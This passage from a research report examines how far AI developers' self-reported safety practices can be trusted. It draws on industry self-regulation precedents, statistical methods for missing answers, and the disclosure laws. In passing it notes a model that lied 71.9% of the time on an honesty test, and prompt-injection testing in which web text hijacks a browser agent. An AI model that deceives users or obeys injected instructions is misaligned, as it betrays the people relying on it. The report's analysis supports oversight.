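That is a reason to be cautious about the AI Safety Index, where companies that answered the questionnaire have recently scored higher than the others. The scores depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a similar pattern is possible.

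### Chemical companies that promised to pollute less

The American chemical industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, a few years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the industry was poor. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, including an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but could set their own targets. They assessed their own progress each year, and each company's chief executive signed the result. The association didn't require outside checks and hadn't expelled anyone for falling short.

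King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used data on the toxic emissions that factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others in the same branch of the industry, adjusting for size.

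Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than nonmembers, but this result is less certain because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The emissions data also came from the companies, so members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully.

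In a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt better with the fact that companies choose whether to join. They used circumstances at a firm's other plants to predict whether the firm would be a member. For example, if a plant in New Jersey faces local pressure to pollute less, its owner has more reason to join, but that pressure shouldn't directly affect the owner's plant in Louisiana.

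A study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that members' plants didn't cut pollution more than comparable nonmembers' plants. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, adjusted for plant size, rose by 7 to 9% relative to nonmembers'. Membership therefore offset roughly one year of the average plant's reductions, which were about 6% a year.

Neither study checked the chief executives' self-assessments, which may have been accurate. A company can appoint the right managers, hold the required meetings and still pollute as much as before. Similarly, an AI developer can truthfully report that it has a safety team and a published framework, even if neither ever affects a product decision.

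King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with self-regulation in the American nuclear industry, which had a reputation for working well. The nuclear operators' association twice passed its own assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the chemical industry's reply that it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and introduced a security programme with third-party verification.

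### Nursing homes that left out serious falls

American nursing homes must record residents' falls in regular assessments. Medicare uses these records to calculate the fall rates on Care Compare, its website for people choosing a home. When a fall sends a resident to hospital, the hospital bills Medicare. The hospital has no stake in the home's rating, so researchers can use its bills to check what the home reported.

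Hospital bills from 2011 to 2015 show 150,828 falls with major injuries among nursing home residents. The homes had reported only 57.5% of these falls in the item used to calculate the published rate. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* covers 13,179 homes and gives a similar result for long-stay residents, with homes reporting 60.0% of 98,669 hospital stays after serious falls. They reported 67.7% of 39,894 hospital stays for severe pressure ulcers.

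Homes differed greatly in the share of falls they reported, from 33.0% in the group that reported least to 94.3% in the group that reported most. If one home from each group had ten serious falls, the first would report about three and the second about nine, so the first would look three times safer.

HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, a 2025 report by the US health department's inspector general, found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls under review. A family that chose a home for its low fall rate may therefore have chosen one that kept poor records. The inspector general had already found that home health agencies failed to report 55% of such falls accurately, according to HHS OIG (2026).

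Unlike most of the power companies' reports, these records were wrong, but not every omission was deliberate. For instance, homes missed more falls among short-stay residents, whom the staff probably knew less well. Still, a home has little reason to look for mistakes that improve its rating.

### What AI companies promised the White House

AI researchers have mostly compared companies' promises with what the same companies later published. They have no records as complete as hospital bills to check developers' answers against.

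Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect their model weights from theft. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

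A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information. The scores therefore don't show that companies broke almost half of their promises. The problem is most obvious for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about how. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but the individual companies' scores average 17%.

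The scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues used only what companies said about themselves and left out leaks and press reports, so a company could earn a point for an exaggerated claim. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but only eight of the 16 make models that produce them.

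The gaps between indicators are more informative. All 16 companies had reported what their models can do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for every type of risk named in the commitment. This fits the pattern in other inventories, where companies prefer to report on subjects that reflect well on them, but it doesn't show that any company exaggerated.

A year after the White House commitments, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to adopt policies for evaluating the most serious risks. The Midas Project (2025), an AI industry watchdog, found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept that promise.

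### Safety frameworks and what companies did later

Safety frameworks are also promises about what a company will do if its models become dangerous. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and found a median score of about 18%. Vague wording often made it difficult to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

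The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that few outsiders have compared the frameworks with what companies did afterwards. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) describes several cases that the Midas Project has documented.

xAI provides the clearest example. In August 2025 it published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Even so, an inventory that had listed the limit as one of xAI's practices would already have been out of date.

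OpenAI's case depends more on wording. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The introduction to its safety report says that OpenAI was "activating associated safeguards". Much later in the report, OpenAI concedes that the measures may not appear to meet the standard in its framework. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and required the missing safeguards only for models that can also act independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test for. Two outside critics thought the framework was clear. In either case, a reader who stopped at the introduction would have been too optimistic.

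Google came closest to making a false statement. That same month it released a new version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers from the timing and the scores that Deep Think had been running on that model or something like it. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, but Google hasn't confirmed the inference.

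The Midas Project looks for broken commitments, so its cases can't be used to estimate how often companies keep them. But the cases do show why it is risky to assume that a company follows its framework.

Companies can also weaken a promise before it constrains them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but his remark suggests that a strict promise can make a company's reports about its own models less reliable, because an honest test result could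 force it to stop work.

### Why companies may say less than they do

Developers also have reasons to understate their practices, since details can help attackers and competitors. Homewood and colleagues mention an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Companies may also lack the right to publish information they share with governments or each other.

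Legal risk can have the same effect. Before a California law on AI safety came into force, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding measures attached to them. A researcher who relied on it alone would have missed commitments that Anthropic had made elsewhere. Gallagher sees the document as an attempt to minimise Anthropic's obligations. It may have been, but it also shows that a company may put less in writing when a court could hold it to the text.

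Companies do hold back information, since their first reports to the Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed details they hadn't made public before. Security concerns can't explain every gap in their disclosures. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had published evidence on each of the three indicators for protecting model weights, so others could probably say more without helping anyone steal the weights.

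A public answer can also help keep a practice in place, because employees and journalists can hold the company to it. xAI had published a numerical limit, so anyone could compare Grok Code Fast 1 with it. Published commitments made xAI, OpenAI and Google easier to criticise, but all three released their models anyway.

Overstatement and understatement can partly offset each other in a total, but both make the entries for individual agents wrong. Companies mostly understate by leaving blanks and overstate in the answers they give. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* lists nine agents with documented sandboxing. Suppose two of these have a sandbox that hardly anyone switches on, and five of the other 21 have one that their developers never described. The true number would then be 12, only three more than the index shows, but a reader who relied on the index would be wrong about seven agents.

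Developers' silence probably causes more errors in today's inventories than exaggeration does, because so many safety cells are empty. Exaggeration is the bigger concern in the cells that are filled.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI developers

The nursing home results are the least applicable to AI developers. Homes had a legal duty to report falls, so they couldn't openly decline to answer. An AI developer with an embarrassing answer can skip the question, which is safer than lying. Leaving out a fall also takes no effort, whereas a developer without a stop button would have to make a false claim to say it had one. The closest parallel in AI is safety incident reporting, where a company can look better just by failing to record what went wrong. People compiling an inventory shouldn't assume that 43% of developers' answers are false, but they should be wary of a developer that reports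 no incidents.

The power companies exaggerated their progress even though a federal regulator already had the data that would reveal the exaggeration. AI developers usually face no such check, so exaggeration should be more tempting for them. King and Lenox could do their study only because chemical companies had to report their emissions. In many industries, they wrote, such a study "would be almost impossible".

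However, journalists and watchdogs read the largest AI developers' documents closely, and nobody watches thousands of nursing homes that closely. OpenAI or Google would therefore take a bigger risk by lying outright than a nursing home takes by not reporting a fall, though smaller developers get less scrutiny.

AI products also change faster than chemical plants. A developer can describe its tests accurately in April and replace the model in May, so an honest answer can become false if it doesn't include a date and the name of the model.

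Responsible Care is the closest match to AI safety pledges. Like most of them, it was voluntary, self-assessed and mainly about procedures. Companies joined while the public was losing trust in their industry, and those that polluted more were more likely to join. AI pledges might attract a different mix of companies, but until someone can measure the results, signing one isn't evidence that a company's practices are safer. The AI Safety Index counts signing the EU's code of practice under information sharing, which fits better than risk assessment.

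## Which statistical corrections work with about thirty developers?

Most statistical methods for dealing with missing answers work best in surveys of hundreds or thousands of people. An inventory of AI developers may have only 30 entries and fewer than ten replies.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is a good test case for estimating how many agents have been safety-tested by their developers. The researchers found published results from the developer's own safety tests for five of the 30 agents and none for the other 25. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that the five disclosures are true and that the researchers know nothing about the other 25 agents.

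### Why an ordinary confidence interval doesn't help

Many researchers would give five out of 30 a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 35%. The interval accounts for chance differences between random samples. If the researchers had drawn the 30 agents at random from thousands, another draw could have given a different count.

But the index team didn't draw a sample. It included every agent it found that met its criteria, so the 30 agents are the whole group that the index describes. An inventory that covers every eligible developer has no sampling error. The textbook formula agrees, because the standard error for a sample of *n* from a group of *N* contains the factor

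√((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1))

which is zero when *n* equals *N*.

The interval is also misleading because it doesn't account for the 25 missing answers, which are the source of the uncertainty. Its upper end of 35% suggests that developers can't have tested most of the agents, but they might have tested all 30.

A confidence interval wouldn't justify generalising to smaller agents or next year's products, because the index chose its agents partly for their popularity and their developers' size, so they aren't a random sample of either group. The team also acknowledges that it may have missed some eligible agents. Any such omissions would be gaps in the list, not random sampling error.

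### Bounds and tipping points

The safest way to handle missing answers is to work out the lowest and highest values the true figure could take. If *K* of *N* agents have a documented practice and *M* are unknown, the true share *T* lies within these bounds:

*K*/*N* ≤ *T* ≤ (*K* + *M*)/*N*

For internal testing, the share is somewhere between 5/30 (17%) and 30/30 (100%). The gap between the bounds is *M*/*N*, the share of answers that are missing. A larger inventory doesn't narrow the gap unless the response rate also improves.

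The economist Charles Manski did much to popularise bounds of this kind. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that, except in special cases, researchers must make untestable assumptions to get a single figure from incomplete data. Bounds require no assumption about why developers stayed silent, but they are often very wide and rely on the disclosures being true.

A range as wide as 17% to 100% becomes more informative when combined with a tipping point, the number of silent developers that would have to follow the practice to change a conclusion. Five of the 30 agents already have published results, so a majority of 16 would have been tested internally if developers had tested at least 11 of the other 25, or 44%. Most agents would be untested only if developers had tested no more than nine of those 25.

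| Practice | Documented | Bounds | Needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party testing | 3 of 30 | 10–100% | 13 of the other 27 |
| Internal safety testing | 5 of 30 | 17–100% | 11 of the other 25 |
| Sandboxing | 9 of 30 | 30–100% | 7 of the other 21 |
| Bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure | 18 of 30 | 60–100% | None |
| Stop controls | 20 of 30 | 67–100% | None |

The upper bounds would be lower if the AI Agent Index had confirmed that some agents lack a practice. Even so, for the practices in the last two rows, most of the agents have them whatever the silent developers do. The index also identifies 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, four of which have published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Seven would be a majority, so only three of the other nine would need to have such evaluations.

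Researchers can narrow the bounds with assumptions that readers can judge for themselves. Ten of the 30 agents come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all of which publish safety tests of some agents. Only five of the 30 agents have published results, so at least five of these ten do not. It seems unlikely that companies that test some of their agents would release others without any tests. Counting five more agents as tested raises the lower bound to 33%. Developers would then need to have tested only six of the remaining 20 agents for a majority of the 30 to have been tested.

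Knowing in which direction the developers who don't respond differ from those who do can also narrow the range of possible values. *Estimating Nonresponse Bias in Mail Surveys* (Armstrong and Overton, 1977) gives the example of a survey with an 80% response rate in which 1% of respondents plan to buy a product. The true figure is between 0.8% and 20.8%, but if nonrespondents are less likely to plan to buy it than respondents, the figure can't be higher than 1%. The same assumption doesn't narrow the range for internal testing. The "respondents" there are the five agents with published tests, all of which developers tested, so assuming that developers test the other agents no more often leaves the upper bound at 100%. The assumption would help more with a questionnaire that also collected negative answers.

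The assumption can also be wrong. In the first two editions of the AI Safety Index, the companies that answered scored lower on average than those that didn't. Armstrong and Overton tested how well three business-school professors could predict the direction of the bias in published surveys. Of the questions with a clear bias, the professors' consensus was right on 64% and wrong on 4%, and it missed the bias in the rest. A housewife and two high-school students did about as well using the rule that people answer more readily if the subject interests them. A panel of AI experts might not predict the bias much better.

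Even the lower bound depends on how a researcher defines testing. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry lists "None found" for internal safety evaluations and results, but another field describes safety testing against prompt injection, in which text on a web page hijacks the agent. Perplexity, Comet's developer, seems to have tested the browser without publishing results that met the index's definition. If a researcher counts this as internal testing, the lower bound is 20%.

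Any inventory can calculate bounds from the counts it already has. It should publish them beside every percentage that readers might take as a measure of developers' practices.

### Following up a random few of the silent developers

A research team with limited time could pursue a few developers that haven't responded intensively instead of sending everyone another reminder. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed this approach for surveys in 1946, with a cheap first survey followed by a more expensive attempt to interview everyone in a random subsample of those who hadn't answered (described in Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017, *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*).

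If *x* of the *n* agents in the subsample turn out to have the practice, the estimate for the whole inventory is

(*K* + *M* × *x*/*n*)/*N*

Suppose the team picks eight of the 25 silent agents at random, pursues their developers until all of them answer, and learns that three of the eight had been tested internally. The estimated share of all 30 agents that had been tested internally is then (5 + 25 × 3/8)/30, or 48%.

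The method allows silent developers to differ from the others in any way, because the team learns about them directly. But it assumes that the answers don't depend on how or when the team asks. This assumption could fail if a developer starts testing after the first email, or describes its tests more generously in a phone call than it would have in writing.

A confidence interval makes sense here because the team randomly selected the eight agents it looked into. The usual formulas assume a very large population, but these eight are almost a third of the silent group. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) gives an efficient way to calculate exact intervals for a sample from a small, fixed group.

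The method goes through every possible number of tested agents among the 25 and rejects those that would make the result too unlikely. If developers had tested only three of the 25, a random eight would include all three 2.4% of the time. If they had tested 18, a random eight would include three or fewer 1.7% of the time. Both figures fall below the cut-off of 2.5% at each end, which leaves 4 to 17. Adding the five known cases gives 9 to 22 of the 30 agents, or 30% to 73%. A formula for large populations would have given about 24% to 80%.

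That range is still wide, but about half as wide as the original bounds. With the same confidence, the team could conclude that most of the 30 agents had been through internal tests only if at least six of the eight had, and could rule out a majority only if none had. If the team got answers on 16 agents and six had been tested, the estimate would again be 48%, but the interval would narrow to 37–60%.

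Some developers would probably still refuse. Coppock and colleagues handle this by combining the follow-up with bounds. If the developers of two of the eight agents refuse and three of the other six agents are tested, the number tested among all eight is between three and five. The estimate is then between 48% and 69%, and allowing for chance widens the range to 30%–87%.

They also suggest a compromise, assuming that a share δ of those who refuse could have any answer and that the rest resemble those who answered the follow-up. If δ is one half, the estimate is between 53% and 64% before allowing for chance. Publishing results for several values of δ would let readers see how much the estimate depends on the refusals.

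A few refusals are enough to remove this method's advantage. Suppose the team instead sends ordinary reminders to everyone and gets answers on 12 of the 25 agents, and five of those 12 are tested. The 12 aren't a random sample, but simple bounds put the true figure between 33% and 77%. That range is about as wide as the interval from the eight complete answers, and it is certain to contain the true figure if the answers are honest. If two of the eight refuse, the follow-up does worse than the ordinary reminders.

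The selection also has to be random. If the researchers pursue the companies where they know someone, they may learn little about the others. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* makes a similar point about business surveys and mentions some drawbacks of the method, including more variable weights. In the example, each agent in the follow-up represents about three nonrespondents, so changing one answer would move the estimate by ten percentage points.

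Statistical agencies use random follow-up. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey in which interviewers telephoned only a random subsample of the people who hadn't responded.

To use this method, an index of AI agents should sample developers instead of agents, since one conversation with OpenAI could cover all five of its products. The interval would then have to account for the tendency of agents from the same developer to have similar answers. The team could also put the silent developers in random order and work down the list, finishing each one before starting the next. If time ran out, those it had reached would still be a random sample.

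Of the methods that produce an estimate, following up with nonresponding developers through several months of calls and personal introductions is the most promising for a small inventory. Nobody knows how many would answer, because the 2025 index made only one correction request with one deadline. The team could publish the totals without naming anyone, which might make companies more willing to agree.

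### Weighting the developers that answered

Weighting uses the developers that answered to represent similar ones that didn't. If one in five developers of a certain type answers, each answer from that type counts five times. Let *p̂*ᵢ be the estimated probability that developer *i* answers, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if it has the practice and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted share, summing only over the developers that answered, is

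Σ(*y*ᵢ/*p̂*ᵢ) / Σ(1/*p̂*ᵢ)

This removes the bias if answers are missing at random among developers of the same type.

A large survey can estimate well how likely each person was to respond. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had data on everyone it contacted, including their field, publications, citations, academic age and earlier use of AI. It used a separate model for each field to estimate how likely a researcher was to respond. Such a model can have up to 14 terms if it includes the other four characteristics, their squares and their pairwise combinations.

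An inventory also contains a lot of information about the developers that don't answer, such as their size, country and products. But with seven respondents, a model with 14 terms could predict perfectly who answered. It would give each respondent an estimated 100% probability of answering and therefore a weight of one, so the corrected figure would be identical to the uncorrected one.

Using only one characteristic avoids that problem but creates others. Suppose a researcher weights by type of agent, and the AI Agent Index received answers on five chat agents, four of which are tested, and two enterprise agents, one of which is tested.

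| Type | Agents | Answers | Weight per answer | Tested, among answers | Estimated tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 5 | 2.4 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Enterprise | 13 | 2 | 6.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Browser | 5 | 0 | Undefined | – | Unknown |

For chat and enterprise agents together, the estimate is 16.1 out of 25, or 64%. If the other enterprise agent had also been tested, the estimate would have been 90%, so one answer from one company changes the result by 26 percentage points.

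Weighting gives no estimate for browser agents, because their weight would be five divided by zero. The researcher could merge them with another type, but that would assume the two types are alike. Otherwise the researcher can go back to bounds, which put the figure for all 30 agents between 54% and 70%, depending on how many of the five browser agents are tested. This range still relies on two enterprise agents to represent 13.

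Sometimes no company in a group submits a report. Wan and colleagues contacted at least five Chinese companies for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and none did. Zhipu AI didn't respond, 01.AI and Baidu declined, and the researchers compiled the reports for Alibaba and DeepSeek themselves. Weighting the seven reports from companies in other countries can't show what a Chinese company would have written.

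The reasons companies gave for declining also make the missing-at-random assumption hard to defend. One said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. A third thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies focused on business customers, although all four business-focused companies in the index sent reports. So companies of the same type can make opposite decisions, and those decisions may be related to what they would have disclosed.

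*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024), a paper about election polls, calls weighting and filling in missing answers "useless" when the pollster knows nothing about how nonrespondents would have answered. Weighting isn't feasible for an inventory with seven respondents, and attempting it would give readers the false impression that the researchers had dealt with nonresponse.

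### Comparing early and late respondents

Another approach uses the developers that answered late as a guide to those that never answered. Armstrong and Overton explain that this assumes people who respond less readily are more like those who don't respond at all. If 60% of early respondents and 40% of late ones have a practice, the share among nonrespondents is probably below 40%.

In one version of the method, the researcher extends the trend to the last person who responded. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the shares with the practice in the first and second waves of replies. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the cumulative response rates at the end of each wave. The estimate for the silent group is

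*A*₂ + (*A*₂ − *A*₁) × (*X*₂ − *X*₁)/*X*₂

Armstrong and Overton tested the approach on published mail surveys, checking its predictions against a third wave of answers. For 53 questions where they had reason to expect bias, this version cut the average error from 4.8% to 2.7%. It made little difference on the other questions. But the first waves in these surveys had a median of about 1,000 replies.

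The AI Agent Index sent one request and doesn't publish when developers replied, so it has no waves to compare. Suppose developers had replied about four of the 30 agents in a first wave and three in a second. If three of the first four agents and one of the last three are tested, the trend is steeply downward, and the formula gives about 15% for the agents without replies and 25% for all 30. Changing one answer, so that two of the last three are tested, raises those estimates to 63% and 65%.

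Another version of the method extends the trend to the middle of the silent group. In the 25% case, it predicts that −121% of the silent agents are tested. Armstrong and Overton rule out negative values, but this result shows how far a researcher has to extend the line when only 23% have answered.

The assumption is also doubtful for AI companies. A late reply may mean that the lawyers took three weeks or the email arrived just before Christmas. The AI Safety Index allows a rough check, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered for the first time in its December 2025 edition. They averaged 2.38, compared with 1.53 for the three companies that had answered before. Extending that trend would put the companies that were still silent above 2.38, but they averaged 1.03, so the method would have got the direction wrong. However, joining a later edition isn't quite the same as replying late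 to one survey.

Inventories should still record the date of every reply, since it costs almost nothing. With seven replies, though, the dates can't support a correction.

### Heckman's selection model

James Heckman's selection model, from 1979, is more ambitious because it allows for answers that are missing not at random. It has one equation for whether a developer answers and another for the outcome of interest, such as the number of safety practices it follows. The researcher also estimates whether developers that are unexpectedly willing to answer tend to have unexpectedly good outcomes. If so, the average among respondents is too high by

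ρ × σ × φ(*c*)/Φ(*c*)

Here ρ is the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two equations, and σ is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the outcome. Φ(*c*) is the probability of answering, calculated from the normal distribution, and φ(*c*) is the height of that distribution's bell curve at *c*. With a response rate of 23%, φ(*c*)/Φ(*c*) is about 1.31.

Suppose the outcome is how many of eight safety practices a developer follows, with σ equal to two. If ρ is 0.5, respondents follow 1.3 more practices on average than developers in general. If ρ is 0.9, they follow 2.4 more, and if ρ is −0.5, they follow 1.3 fewer. The correction therefore depends almost entirely on ρ, which the researcher can't observe directly.

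According to Coppock and colleagues, estimating a selection model requires either strong assumptions about the shape of the distributions or an instrumental variable. It is hard to think of a variable that affects whether a developer answers without directly affecting its safety practices. A large policy team makes it easier to answer questionnaires, but developers with one may also have more safety staff. A developer's country affects its holidays, which could affect whether it answers, but also affects which regulations it has to follow.

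The inventory could create such a variable by choosing at random which developers get a phone call as well as an email. Suppose three of 15 developers answer without a call and six of 15 answer with one. The calls would have brought in about three extra developers, and the model's estimates for reluctant companies would be based on those three. The approach is sound but needs hundreds of companies. With 30, the team would do better to call everyone or follow up a random subsample.

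### Correcting for practices that desk research misses

The index's count of internal testing came from public documents, so researchers can also treat desk research as an imperfect test that detects only some of the practices that exist. Epidemiologists have the same problem when a screening test misses some people with a disease and gives a false alarm for others. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, corrects for both errors:

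true share = (observed share − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

In an inventory, *s* is the share of real practices that researchers find through desk research. The false-find rate, *f*, is the share of agents without the practice that researchers wrongly credit with it. If *s* is 40%, *f* is zero, and researchers credit 16.7% of agents with the practice, the implied true share is 0.167/0.40, or about 42%.

| Share of real practices found | True share, no false finds | True share, 5% false finds |
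|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 47% |
| 40% | 42% | 33% |
| 60% | 28% | 21% |
| 80% | 21% | 16% |

Small changes in the assumptions can change the estimate a lot. False finds matter especially because most entries are empty. If 5% of untested agents are mistakenly credited with testing, the estimate falls from 42% to 33%. Developers' exaggerations have the same effect as researchers' errors, since both add nonexistent practices to the inventory.

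Even though the inventory covers every agent, its count also depends on chance, because a practice may or may not leave a public trace. Suppose each real practice has an independent 40% chance of appearing in the index, and there are no false finds. If the index contains five cases, the 95% range for the true number is 6 to 25, or 20% to 83% of agents. The range would be wider if the researchers didn't know the 40% exactly.

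The formula also assumes that desk research works equally well for every developer, but secretive companies leave fewer traces. Correcting each group of developers separately doesn't fully solve this, because if researchers find no tests in a group, *f* is zero and the formula gives zero for that group, even if desk research would miss most tests there. Suppose all five published results came from the ten agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make, and desk research finds 60% of the tests at these companies. The formula would estimate that 8.3 of those ten agents were tested and none of the other 20, or 28% of all 30.

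The 40% combines how often developers publish something about a practice with how often researchers find what they publish. For example, developers might publish half of their practices and researchers might find 80% of those. Wan and colleagues' automated search found material that their own team had overlooked, but it helps only with the second rate because it can't find tests that a company has never mentioned in public.

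To estimate both parts together, researchers need a group of agents whose practices they know from another source, such as confidential interviews or official records. They can then check how many of those practices the index found. A random follow-up would also work. In the earlier example, the estimate based on the follow-up was that developers had tested about 14.4 of the 30 agents. Desk research had found five of these, or 35%. Putting 35% into the formula for the same inventory gives 48% again, but researchers could use the 35% figure for the next edition, or cautiously for a similar practice, without following up with the developers again.

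The 40% is an assumption until someone does such a check. An inventory could still publish a table with several values, so that readers can see what follows from their own view of how many practices desk research finds.

### What a small inventory can use

| Method | Data needed | Verdict for about 30 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence interval | A random sample | Wrong for a complete list, but suitable for a random follow-up |
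| Bounds and tipping points | Counts of documented, absent and unknown practices | Feasible now for every inventory |
| Random follow-up | Answers from nearly all of the silent developers selected | Feasible with enough persistence; the best route to an estimate |
| Weighting | Characteristics of all developers and several respondents of each type | Not feasible with seven respondents |
| Early and late respondents | Dates of replies and large waves | Not feasible, but worth recording the dates |
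| Selection model | Hundreds of developers and a factor that affects only whether they answer | Not feasible |
| Correction for missed practices | The share of real practices that desk research finds, and the rate of false finds | Feasible as a range of scenarios; a single estimate needs outside evidence |

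## Which outside records can confirm or contradict a developer's answers?

Researchers can correct for practices that desk research misses only if they know some developers' actual practices from another source. Validation means checking an answer against evidence that the developer didn't write for the inventory. Such evidence is growing for the largest AI companies, mainly because of new disclosure laws, but there is very little for most developers of AI agents.

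Much of this evidence also comes from the developer. A company writes its own legal disclosures, but a false one can lead to a fine, so they deserve more trust than its answers to a nonprofit's questionnaire.

### What the disclosure laws require

California's SB 53 was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million (IAPP, *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*). These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model above the compute threshold, they must also summarise their risk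 assessments, give the results and state what part outside evaluators played.

For an inventory, the most useful part of the law is its ban on materially false or misleading statements. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, the ban covers statements about catastrophic risks, how a developer manages them and whether it follows its own framework. The ban also applies outside official documents, so a false answer about one of these subjects on the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire could break the law. The penalty is up to $1 million.

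The ban has large gaps, though. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted developers' good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. So the exemption might cover an employee who sincerely describes a safety rule that the engineers have stopped following. The law's text, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim about whether customers can stop an agent would therefore usually fall outside the ban.

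Some of the information never reaches the public. Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets or security. Under the law, they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, companies left 57% of the applicable questions on internal use blank. The summaries therefore cover the subject where the survey is weakest, but researchers can't see them because the office keeps them confidential.

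New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It lets the state's financial regulator write detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) and lets the attorney general sue over false statements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But its *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, written after lawmakers amended the act, gives a cap of $1 million per violation.

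Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These audits could become the best legal record for inventories, but the requirement doesn't start until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

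The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can fine developers that give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, whereas California's ban covers what companies tell the public. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, but they have to publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risk.

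| Law | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in one account |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Modelled on California's | $1 million, then $3 million |
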